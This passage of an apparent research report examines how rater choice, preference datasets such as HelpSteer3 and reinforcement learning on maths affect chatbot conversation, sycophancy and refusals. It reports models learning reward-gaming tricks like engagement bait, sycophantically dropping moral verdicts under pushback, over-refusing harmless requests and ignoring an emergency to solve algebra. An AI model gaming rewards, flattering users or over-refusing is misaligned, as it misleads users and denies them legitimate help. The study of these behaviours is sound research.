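One of Dzieza's interviewees did both kinds of work within a few weeks. Katya (a pseudonym) had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer before she joined Mercor. Her first project involved writing questions that users might ask, ideal answers and long lists of criteria, but Mercor cancelled it within days. She then evaluated a chatbot's conversations with what appeared to be real users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She judged, among other things, how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

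This is one worker's account, so it can't show how common such projects are, but it does rule out a complete switch to technical work. It also shows why specialists are hard to count. Mercor recruited Katya for her copywriting experience, then gave her what this report calls generalist work. A list of the company's contractors by profession would count her the same way on both projects.

Katya was offered her second project on a Sunday evening, and the online briefing began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Coyne would want someone who knows Vietnamese learners to judge whether a reply would seem rude to them, but nothing in Katya's account suggests that Mercor chose her on that basis. The company was still paying for judgments of tone, but possibly from people poorly placed to make them.

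Other listings ask for expertise in informal kinds of talk. One sought a specialist in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain a joke clearly and logically, with reference to slang, trends and social norms. Mercor pays poets $150 an hour to grade poems. Demand for voice actors has also risen, and one advertisement told applicants they might have to record authentic, emotionally resonant speech. Some contractors still do simple general work. Futurism mentions a video editor who had spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor.

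These listings suggest that companies are starting to hire specialists to judge some parts of ordinary conversation. They have found people who are good at jokes, verse and speech. It is less clear whom they would hire to judge a reply to "I'm done with her", since almost everybody has relevant experience and there is no licence for it.

Working conditions may matter as much as credentials. Almost every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that projects grew more demanding over time, while the time allowed and the pay both fell. One retail specialist's time limit for each task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to make her questions harder for them, which the data firms forbid. Some of the expert judgment her client paid for therefore came from a chatbot. If Lohmar is right that people judge moral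 questions better after reflection, shrinking time limits will also make chatbots' moral advice worse, whoever the raters are.

### Inside one preference dataset

A published dataset shows who rates what more exactly than job advertisements can. The AI chip company NVIDIA, which also builds language models, released one in March 2025. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The prompts came from collections of real ChatGPT conversations, and 17 language models wrote the replies. Three to five people compared each pair of replies and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

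| Part | Comparisons | Share | Requirement for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No credential in a field |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) | 4,918 | 12.2% | A degree in a relevant subject |

Specialist raters, as this report defines them, judged the code and STEM parts, which make up 34% of the total. The multilingual raters are a borderline case because fluency is a qualification, but hundreds of millions of people have it.

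NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had 9,125 comparisons and no code or multilingual parts. In the newer dataset, the share of general comparisons fell from nearly all to less than half, while their number roughly doubled. This is an example of the difference between share and number described in the theory section.

The "General" part covers much more than ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues chose its prompts to span a range of topics and levels of complexity. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, just under 2% of messages concern companionship and social or emotional issues. If the general part had the same share, it would contain fewer than 375 comparisons on those subjects, or fewer than 100 each if they were split evenly among bereavement, panic, loneliness and quarrels with flatmates.

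*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on an earlier family of open models, reports that general English made up about 82% of the company's human comparisons, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. The difference from NVIDIA's 46% does not establish a trend, because the two companies had different purposes and drew their categories differently. Meta published no total, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its 82% represents more or fewer comparisons than NVIDIA's 18,638.

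### Comparisons that NVIDIA removed

Two of NVIDIA's filters affect ordinary conversation. The first removed prompts and replies that might be unsafe, which for Wang and colleagues includes profanity, harmful or illegal content, bias and stereotypes, and personally identifiable information. These exclusions are sensible for a dataset that anyone can download, but they remove most of the cases in which a rater might reasonably prefer a refusal, so a reward model can't learn from the remaining comparisons when a refusal is better. They may also reduce the number of personal conversations, because people tend to swear when they are furious with a friend and to use names when they describe a family quarrel.

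The second filter deals with disagreement among raters, who scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most closely and discarded the others as outliers. If those three still differed by more than two points, it dropped the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something. Otherwise it averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

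Suppose the first reply about the cancelled dinner is gentle and the second is blunt, and five raters give these scores:

$$-3,\quad -2,\quad +1,\quad +2,\quad +3$$

The three closest scores are +1, +2 and +3. They span two points, so the comparison stays in the dataset. Their average is +2, so the blunt reply is recorded as better. Two of the five raters preferred the gentle reply, one of them as strongly as the scale allowed, but their scores don't affect the result.

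With only three raters, the outcome depends on how strongly they disagree. NVIDIA would drop a comparison scored −2, +1 and +2 because the scores span four points. Scores of −1, +1 and +1 span two points and average 0.33, which rounds to zero, meaning a tie. NVIDIA includes such ties in its release but did not use them to train its reward models.

The filter also makes a majority look larger than it is. Take the earlier assumption that 70% of people prefer the gentle reply and 30% the blunt one. Suppose three raters judge each pair and everyone gives a score of −2 or +2. A comparison then survives only if all three agree, which happens with probability

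$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.343 + 0.027 = 0.37$$

NVIDIA would discard 63% of the comparisons, and the gentle reply would win about 93% of those it kept (0.343/0.37). This would turn a 70% majority into a 93% majority before training starts, and Slocum and colleagues showed that training exaggerates majorities further.

NVIDIA's procedure discards the percentages that Coyne would have a company keep. This is mostly a benefit for chemistry questions, because a rater who disagrees with two competent colleagues has probably made a mistake. For tone, the company may need to know about the disagreement, because someone who wants a blunt reply to bad news hasn't misread the question.

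The agreement figures for the finished dataset are therefore a poor measure of how far people agree on such matters. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.896 for the general part, about the same as for STEM and code. They credit this level of agreement partly to the removal of outliers and disputed comparisons.

### How each part affected the reward model

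Wang and colleagues trained the same reward model on different parts of the data and tested each version on RM-Bench, a benchmark with sections on chat, safety, mathematics and code. The chat and safety sections are the closest to ordinary conversation. Their scores are the percentage of choices the model got right.

| Training data | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 73.6 | 91.4 |
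| Everything except general | 74.0 | 94.5 |
| Everything except STEM | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Everything except code | 67.7 | 88.0 |
| General only | 71.9 | 93.5 |
| STEM only | 70.9 | 94.3 |
| Code only | 67.3 | 89.8 |
| Multilingual only | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| General, STEM and code | 75.4 | 90.4 |

The chat score rose slightly when general comparisons were left out, which suggests they aren't essential for chat. The reward model trained only on STEM comparisons came within a point of the one trained only on general comparisons, despite using about a quarter as much data. On the face of it, these results are encouraging for a company that wants to rely on specialists.

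The chat section only tests whether a reward model can detect errors. Its designers took good replies from one strong model and made the worse replies by inserting errors, sometimes by changing a single word. The section never tests whether a reward model prefers the kinder of two accurate replies, so the result doesn't show whether general comparisons matter for tone. The safety scores are somewhat more reassuring. Every version reached at least 88% although NVIDIA had filtered out unsafe prompts, probably because they all started from a version of Llama that Meta had already trained to handle such requests. Apparently, a company can leave refusals out of one round of data without the model losing everything it had learned about them.

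Surprisingly, the multilingual data, rated by people chosen for fluency, produced the best chat score by more than ten points. The reason seems to be style. When both the correct and incorrect replies were short, the reward model trained on the three English parts chose correctly 84.6% of the time. When the correct reply was short and the incorrect one was long, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The multilingual version's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English data had trained the reward model to score long replies higher, often even when they were incorrect.

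The preference for stronger verdicts probably has little to do with degrees, since the English data includes the general part too. Scale AI managed all three English parts, and a firm called Translated managed the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts. The prompts and languages also differed, so something else could be the cause. Still, two datasets with the same mix of credentials could produce chatbots with different manners if different firms instructed the raters.

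Combining the two groups also shows the pooling problem in practice. The reward model trained on all four parts scored 73.6 on chat, below both the English version (75.4) and the multilingual version (86.2). Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two groups treated length and formatting. A second kind of reward model, which writes a critique of a reply before scoring it, was less affected. Its overall RM-Bench score was 82.7 with all four parts, against 82.8 for English and 84.2 for multilingual, and on another benchmark the combined data gave the best result of the three. But this kind of model needs more than 100 times as much computing power to score a reply, so it is hard to use in large-scale training.

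None of these scores shows how well a chatbot trained with the reward model will perform. When Wang and colleagues trained a chatbot with each reward model, the English version produced the better one, despite its weaker chat score. That chatbot scored 9.24 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, while the one trained with the multilingual version scored 8.81. On WildBench's requests for information and advice, they scored 62.2 and 58.4. AI judges, too, often give long replies higher scores, which may account for some of the difference.

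### Why ordinary prompts teach little about refusals

HelpSteer3 records one overall preference for each pair of replies, while *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) records separate comparisons on five qualities, with ties allowed. Fifteen experienced annotators at the data firm Toloka compared its 2,205 pairs, which cover seven languages. The dataset is for testing AI judges, so developers should not train on it, but it shows how much information each quality yields.

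| Quality | Ties | Pairs with a preferred reply (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 1,900 |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 1,360 |
| Relevance | 42.7% | 1,260 |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 610 |
| Safety | 94.6% | 120 |

A reward model learns nothing about safety from a comparison in which the two replies tie on safety. At this rate, a company would need about 18,500 comparisons to get 1,000 in which one reply was safer, which is almost exactly the size of HelpSteer3's general part. Each PRIMEAPE example took 12 minutes on average, which comes to $5 at $25 an hour. At that price, the 1,000 useful safety judgments would cost over $90,000, although the company would also get judgments of the other four qualities.

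The 94.6% partly reflects the design. The guidelines excluded refusals, and Mikhailov and colleagues preferred prompts that a person could assess without specialist knowledge. Few of those prompts were likely to draw a dangerous reply from a modern chatbot. A collection of questions about drugs, weapons and self-harm would have far fewer ties. But most ordinary prompts are harmless too, so hiring more generalists to compare replies to everyday messages would barely help with refusals. A company has to look for borderline messages, such as the question about paracetamol and a three-year-old, and make sure that one reply refuses and the other doesn't.

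Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models have to memorise refusals, which points to the same conclusion. NVIDIA's unsafe-content filter and PRIMEAPE's guidelines both exclude much of the material a company would need, so the company would have to fill the gap with other data.

The results for tone were very different. Annotators had a preference about naturalness, meaning which reply sounded more human, in more than 60% of pairs, so everyday prompts do provide plenty of information about manner. But annotators recorded ties on naturalness in 2.5% of the Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of the French ones. Some of the prompts were the same in both languages, though the replies were not. Only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, and the team was small, so a few individuals' habits could account for most of the gap. If NVIDIA had collected its data this way, the choice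 of a single French rater could have decided whether a reward model learned anything from French speakers about sounding natural.

In about one pair in ten, annotators preferred one reply on one quality and the other reply on another. A single overall verdict hides this trade-off, which gives some support to Coyne's proposal for separate pipelines. But separate pipelines would be expensive and would change the outcome for only a minority of replies.

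Mikhailov and colleagues found AI judges weak at rating naturalness, though they would be a cheap way to fill gaps in naturalness ratings. The five best of the 12 judges tested agreed with one another on naturalness (a kappa of 0.47) about twice as much as with people (0.24), so a company that checked one judge against another would overestimate their accuracy. The judges also picked a winner far more often than people did. On safety in Yoruba, three of them matched the human answer only 6% of the time because they almost never called a tie. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken, so current judges may do better.

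### From hiring to training

NVIDIA's openness is unusual, since the leading companies do not publish the mixtures of preference data behind their chatbots. Outsiders know especially little about the data of xAI, the one developer whose change of raters made headlines. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of a transparency index from December 2025, records that the company provided no information on how it acquires its data.

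Dzieza found that contractors know projects by code names and their employer's customer only as "the client". Mercor's contracts bar its contractors from describing their tasks except in the vaguest terms. So even a survey of every contractor might show what people had rated but not which company's chatbot was trained on the ratings.

Headcounts would be hard to interpret in any case, because one person's work can affect training much more than another's. A generalist's comparison is one record among thousands, but a company can use a specialist's rubric to score every reply the chatbot writes to a prompt for as long as it trains on that prompt. A single heavily used rubric on grief might influence a chatbot more than several hundred comparisons would.

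Companies can also give some records more weight than others without changing their raters or payroll. In the earlier invented dataset of 16,000 technical comparisons and 4,000 personal ones, a reward model that pooled everything scored blunt replies higher 70% of the time. If engineers count each personal comparison six times, the technical share falls from 80% to 40%, and blunt replies score higher exactly 50% of the time. If they count each one seven times, gentle replies score higher more often than blunt ones.

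## Training experiments: does practice on checkable tasks improve conversation?

Software can check a chatbot's answers in maths and code. If practice on those tasks also taught the chatbot to reply well to people who are upset or undecided, it would matter less who rated conversation, or how much of it they rated. Researchers have tested whether it does by training small open models in several ways and comparing the results.

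### The same training with different prompts and rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used reinforcement learning to train several copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They used the same algorithm and the same number of prompts (5,000) for each copy, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward.

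The maths prompts were competition problems with known answers. The mixed-subject prompts, mostly from science and engineering, also had known answers, but the chat prompts did not. Either a verifier rewarded correct final answers, or a reward model scored the whole reply without seeing the correct answer.

Two tests measured conversation, both with an AI judge. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of 805 requests on which the judge preferred the model's reply to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for the length of the replies. Arena-Hard works in much the same way, but uses 500 harder requests and compares the model's replies with those of an older GPT-4. MATH500 gives the percentage of 500 maths problems that the model solved.

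| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Mixed subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half chat | Verifier for maths, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
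| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on maths problems raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, so practice on checkable tasks did improve conversation, at least as this test measures it. Training a separate copy on chat raised the score to 61.2. Only about 4% of the chat-trained copy's training prompts were mathematical, yet it solved just three fewer of the 500 maths problems than the maths-trained copy.

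The reward model improved conversation less when the prompts were maths problems. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with maths prompts and 12.7 with mixed-subject prompts, presumably because two correct solutions to an equation can differ little in manner. Ordinary conversation can therefore be missing from the preference data behind the reward model or from the prompts on which the chatbot then practises. A company could pay for thousands of careful judgments of conversations about grief and still gain little from them if its chatbot practised mostly on maths problems.

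The chatbot could practise maths alongside chat and still do well at conversation. Trained on half maths and half chat under one reward model, it scored 54.0 and 76.6 on the conversation tests and did as well at maths as the copy trained only on maths under that reward model. Scores also rose with more chat practice. A copy trained on 1,000 chat prompts scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval, above the 29.9 from 5,000 maths problems, and 3,000 prompts raised the score to 46.4. The larger sets also meant more training steps, which may account for some of the rise.

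The pattern held for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and for two smaller reward models. It also held when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, but the AlpacaEval gap between chat and maths training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The direction of the result is therefore much more reliable than its size. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of these runs with a different random seed, and its scores on most tests changed by up to two points, so small differences in the table mean little.

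### Learning to finish an answer

Part of the gain from maths training probably comes from the model learning to finish its replies, rather than from a better manner. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the starting model's replies ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after maths training. Judges will seldom prefer an unfinished reply, and almost any training that rewards a finished answer would help with this.

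Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that could already hold a conversation. Training on maths with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. On AlpacaEval, the gain from maths training was 17% as large as the gain from chat training for the Llama model, compared with 45% for the Qwen model. The models differ in other ways too, but a company updating an existing chatbot should probably expect a result closer to Llama's.

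In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested a model that other researchers had trained on maths, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 35.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 4.5 for the base version and 37.1 for Alibaba's own chat version. On WildBench, which uses real users' requests and a scale from −100 to 100, it scored 4.9, compared with −65.8 for the base version and 22.2 for the chat version. Maths training again improved conversation, but how close the model came to the chat version depended on the test.

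### Maths before chat, or chat before maths

Companies often train in stages, so a chatbot might learn conversation first and then spend weeks on maths and code. Yin and colleagues tried both orders, with 5,000 prompts at each stage. They used the verifier to score answers in maths and mixed subjects, and the reward model to score chat.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
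|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | None | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat | Maths | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Maths | Chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat | Mixed subjects | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixed subjects | Chat | 80.0 | 50.1 | 81.6 |

Adding maths after chat cut the AlpacaEval score by nine points. Forgetting doesn't easily explain the drop, because the copy that finished with chat scored even lower. Arena-Hard scores hardly changed in either case. Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of training decides which gains last. The maths scores support this, since they were highest when maths came first, but the results of the two conversation tests are too inconsistent to support the same conclusion about chat. A later stage with mixed subjects caused almost no loss, so the drop after maths may have come from the narrowness of the problems.

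### What the tests count as conversation

AlpacaEval consists mostly of requests for information, advice and writing, and Arena-Hard leans towards technical work. Neither contains much emotional support or everyday ethics. The chat prompts used for training have a similar slant. Technology and computing is the largest group, at 24%, followed by arts and entertainment, then lifestyle, food and travel. One prompt is a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

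A model could therefore score 61.2 without having practised a reply to someone whose father has just died. All the tests were single exchanges, so they also don't measure how a model responds when a user replies "you're not listening". Chat practice probably beats maths practice for such messages too, because they resemble maths even less than requests for hotel recommendations do. But Yin and colleagues did not test that, and the reward model might score replies to these messages inaccurately.

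### Thinking before replying

Training on maths often teaches a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether this habit could help with conversation. They trained models on about 7,500 real chat prompts to reason before replying, and a reward model scored the replies. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 58.7 on AlpacaEval and 50.4 on WildBench. A copy trained the same way without the reasoning scored 45.6 and 42.0. In a separate test of a related model, human evaluators also preferred the version that reasoned first.

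Long reasoning therefore does not itself make a model worse at conversation. Models that learned to reason on maths are probably weak at chat because that training never rewarded them for chatting well.

Thinking doesn't always help models understand people, though. *PerSo* (2026), a test built on real-world persuasion, reports that turning thinking on raised the largest Qwen-3.5 model's accuracy at reading emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but made all three models tested slightly worse at reading people's intentions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on questions about what other people believe or feel. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark, but the non-reasoning models did better in every comparison on another.

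Both kinds of model that Bhaskar and colleagues trained also learned tricks that raised their scores without improving the reply. The models that answered immediately overused surface features such as bullet lists, while the thinking models used subtler tricks, including engagement bait. For a lonely user, a reply designed to keep them talking could be worse than a needless bullet list, which is a small nuisance.

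### Keeping a character

A business that wants a chatbot to be gentle with children usually says so in the chatbot's instructions. Training that made the chatbot worse at following instructions would weaken control over tone, even if its default manner stayed the same. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths with a verifier, then having two AI judges score it on PersonaGym, a role-playing test with a five-point scale.

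| Quality | Before | After maths training | After maths training with varied characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character | 3.19 | 3.06 | 3.41 |
| Speaking in character (tone, jargon and style) | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Avoiding toxic replies | 2.91 | 3.25 | 3.03 |
| Average of all five qualities | 2.76 | 2.79 | 2.87 |

The largest fall was in speaking in character, which is the closest of these measures to tone. The average score rose slightly, so the fall is not visible from the average alone. Oh and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, and a fall of 0.13 in staying in character could easily be noise. A simple change brought the tone score back to where it started. They put a randomly chosen character in the instructions for each maths problem and still rewarded only correct answers.

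They explain the loss with a simplified model in which every reply has a style and a line of reasoning. At the ideal end point of training, a verifier multiplies each style's starting share by

$$1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu$$

and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Here $\mu$ is how often that style leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting version. Suppose a model is equally likely to explain a problem gently or briskly, and reaches the right answer 60% of the time when gentle and 80% when brisk. At $\beta = 0.1$, the brisk share rises from 50% to 57%.

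That effect is mild compared with preference training, where, at the same $\beta$, what 80% of raters preferred became 99.9999% of the output. In this model, training with a verifier changes manner only to the extent that manner affects accuracy, while raters' preferences change it directly. But the calculation covers maths problems, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that style and reasoning are harder to separate in practice.

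### Refusing harmful requests and harmless ones

Maths training seems to leave refusals of harmful requests mostly intact. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, sent about 1,400 unsafe prompts to Qwen2.5 models before and after training with verifiable rewards on maths or code. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average change was −0.019, indistinguishable from zero. Models trained instead to imitate worked solutions became 0.83 points more harmful. Cho and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, safety does not change if the lines of reasoning that succeed at maths are just as safe as the rest.

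The average doesn't show that some models gave harmful answers more often after maths training and others less often. On the largest set of prompts, one 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, while a 7-billion-parameter maths model's rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. "Guardrails survive" is a fair summary of the group, but a company would still have to check its own model.

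Cho and colleagues counted only harmful answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Other work covers over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models without added safety training refused fewer harmless requests than models given most kinds of safety training, but answered more harmful ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that one safety method blocked harmful requests well but also blocked many harmless ones, while another blocked fewer of both. Over-refusal in these models therefore seems to come mostly from the safety training that follows the reasoning training.

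More safety examples can reduce over-refusal. In *Reasoning Structure Matters*, over-refusal almost disappeared when one set of examples grew from 500 to 3,000, perhaps because the model saw a wider range of harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards a small model for exploring a harmful line of thought in its reasoning and then giving a safe final answer. That model had the lowest over-refusal of those compared, though someone still had to decide which requests count as harmless.

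### Giving way on moral questions

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how easily models abandon a moral verdict. In one case, a person put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree or make a neutral remark, and asked for a second verdict. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early training to release.

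Training made the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 give way less in its ordinary chat version and more in its reasoning version. Each change was about 15 percentage points or less. Both kinds of training had several stages, so verifiable rewards may not explain these changes.

Huang and Cai also looked at which questions a model gives way on. For Tülu 3, another open model, the version saved just after preference training predicted this pattern in the released model very well, while a sibling trained differently from the same base predicted it poorly. Tülu 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, apparently left the model's weak spots on moral questions almost unchanged, so practice on checkable tasks should not be expected to fix them.

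Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, disagree with Huang and Cai about when the problem starts. They found that models trained only to continue text mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, while every version with later training dropped it more often. Huang and Cai found that models often gave way even before that later training. The methods may explain the conflict. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that the model had itself answered correctly, while Huang and Cai used moral verdicts that researchers had written for the model, which it may drop more readily.

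*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning reduced sycophancy across six models, but that some models used it to justify agreeing with the user. Someone who asks whether to drop a friend may find a reasoned "yes" harder to discount than plain flattery.

### Side effects of copying example answers

In several of these experiments, models trained by imitation often did worse than those trained with rewards. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to copy 5,000 chat examples, its AlpacaEval score fell from 4.3 to 2.6 and its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that when training on maths problems, reinforcement learning preserved or improved other abilities, while imitation often harmed performance on tasks that didn't involve reasoning.

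Earlier research had found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this with a control, training one copy of each model on 15,870 unaltered ChatGPT conversations and another on the same conversations rewritten to be warm. Training on the unaltered conversations cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths from 39% to 25%, while the copy trained on the warm ones scored 41%. Both versions seriously degraded a DeepSeek model. Training models to imitate a narrow set of conversations seems to have caused much of the loss that earlier researchers had blamed on warmth.

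The unaltered conversations also lowered Llama's empathy score on a counselling test from 3.47 to 3.25, while the warm ones raised it to 4.28. An AI judge rated GPT-4o-mini as more empathetic when it was instructed to be warm, but even with the best instructions, GPT-4o-mini gave sycophantic answers 89% of the time.

If the ideal answers that specialists write are nearly all about finance and chemistry, training a chatbot to copy them could change how it talks, even though no specialist rated a personal message. A broad mixture of examples should limit this. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama on 4,803 examples chosen to cover ten sources, including emotional support, its maths accuracy fell by only one point.

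### Noticing that someone is in trouble

*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots would put a maths problem aside in an emergency. In each of its 150 messages, a user mentions their situation and then asks for help with algebra. Some users are in a noisy airport, but one smells burning and has a numb face, possible signs of a stroke, and another is falling with a failed parachute. As the situations became more serious, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined the algebra more often, up to nearly 80% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, almost never declined, and it started on the polynomial even when the user described the possible stroke.

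Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards is responsible, since it rarely rewards a model for leaving a solvable problem unsolved, but they describe the link as a correlation. They compared models from different companies, and GPT-4.1 nano, which was among the worst performers, is not one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The scoring is also crude because it counts any reply with a boxed answer as a failure to refuse. Some Claude and Gemini replies told the user to call an ambulance and then did the algebra, which is odd but much better than not mentioning the stroke.

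Training could directly reward a chatbot for paying attention to the user. *RLVER* (2025), for instance, describes rewards based on a simulated user's emotions. Maths problems provide no such reward, and attention to the user may be the part of conversation that practice on checkable tasks improves least.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers set out to change the raters. Yin and colleagues compared three reward models, but all three had learned from the same preference data. Bhaskar and colleagues came closer by replacing their reward model with a weaker one trained on other data. The average score on three chat tests fell from 35.4 to 14.8, a much larger effect than thinking had. What a reward model has learned clearly matters a great deal, but those two also differed in design, and nobody had separated their raters by background.

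A direct test would start with perhaps 5,000 prompts, half technical and half personal, and two replies to each. Generalists and specialists would both judge every pair, with the same instructions, time limits and data firm, because NVIDIA's dataset suggests that a firm's guidance can shift verdicts. Researchers would then fit one reward model to each group's judgments and use each model to train a copy of the same chatbot, keeping everything except the raters identical.

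Two additions would make the result easier to interpret:

- A second group of generalists, with its own reward model and chatbot, would show how much two chatbots differ when the type of rater stays the same.
- A chatbot trained on specialists' judgments of the technical pairs and generalists' judgments of the personal ones would test the arrangement that should, in theory, do little harm.

Assessing the finished chatbots would be harder than training them. The test messages would have to cover bereavement, quarrels and borderline requests. Each chatbot would probably please people similar to its own raters, so the judges should come from outside both groups of raters, and could include people who have recently been in the situations described. The test would also need to be large. With 500 messages, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a three-point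 lead could easily be luck. Using 2,000 messages would halve the standard error.

Cost is a minor obstacle. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs took 20 to 27 hours on one graphics card, or about three hours on eight. Raters would cost far more than the computing. PRIMEAPE's annotators needed 12 minutes per pair. At that rate, collecting three judgments on each of 5,000 pairs would take 3,000 hours, which would cost $75,000 for generalists at $25 an hour or $300,000 for specialists at $100 an hour. Hiring the specialists and both groups of generalists would cost $450,000, about a ninth of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day.

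A cheaper first step would be to collect the ratings before training any models. If specialists and generalists disagree about personal replies no more than two groups of generalists do, reward models trained on their ratings should turn out much the same, and the training would hardly be worth the cost.

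## Rating experiments: experts and ordinary people judging emotional support

Researchers have already run something like that cheaper comparison for emotional support, asking experts and lay raters to judge the same replies and measuring how closely they agreed. But these experts had trained in counselling, psychiatry or communication, unlike the chemists and accountants whom AI companies have been hiring.

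### Two kind replies, one accusation

Suppose the user whose friend cancelled dinner adds, "She obviously doesn't care about me." Two replies both begin, "It makes sense that you feel hurt. Wanting a friend who turns up isn't asking too much, and you don't have to decide anything tonight." One continues, "But she clearly doesn't care about you, and that was wrong of her." The other continues, "She may be struggling with something she hasn't told you about, so it might not be about you."

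Both sound kind, but the agreeing reply turns the user's guess about the friend's motives into a fact, after hearing one side of the story. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, developed a rubric that separates the two. It lists nine behaviours, and a rater scores each one 0 if it is absent and from 1 to 4 if it is present. The scores fell into three groups that tended to rise and fall together, which the researchers named Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Applying the rubric's own examples to the invented replies gives roughly these averages:

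| Quality | Behaviours it covers | Agreeing reply | Reply with another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Acknowledging feelings, affirming the user's worth, calming | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Reframing | Offering another interpretation, explaining some psychology, disputing the user's verdict on who is to blame | 0 | 1.0 |
| Endorsing | Agreeing about motives or what will happen, agreeing about blame, raising the emotional temperature | 1.7 | 0 |

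Endorsing isn't always a mistake. The friend may really not care, and Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can help someone others have treated unfairly. They worry about replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, both scored 8,930 of the replies. Each soothing behaviour appeared in at least 80% of those replies, and each endorsing behaviour appeared in 19% to 40%.

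The instructions changed the replies as follows, in standard deviations from the version with no instructions.

| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

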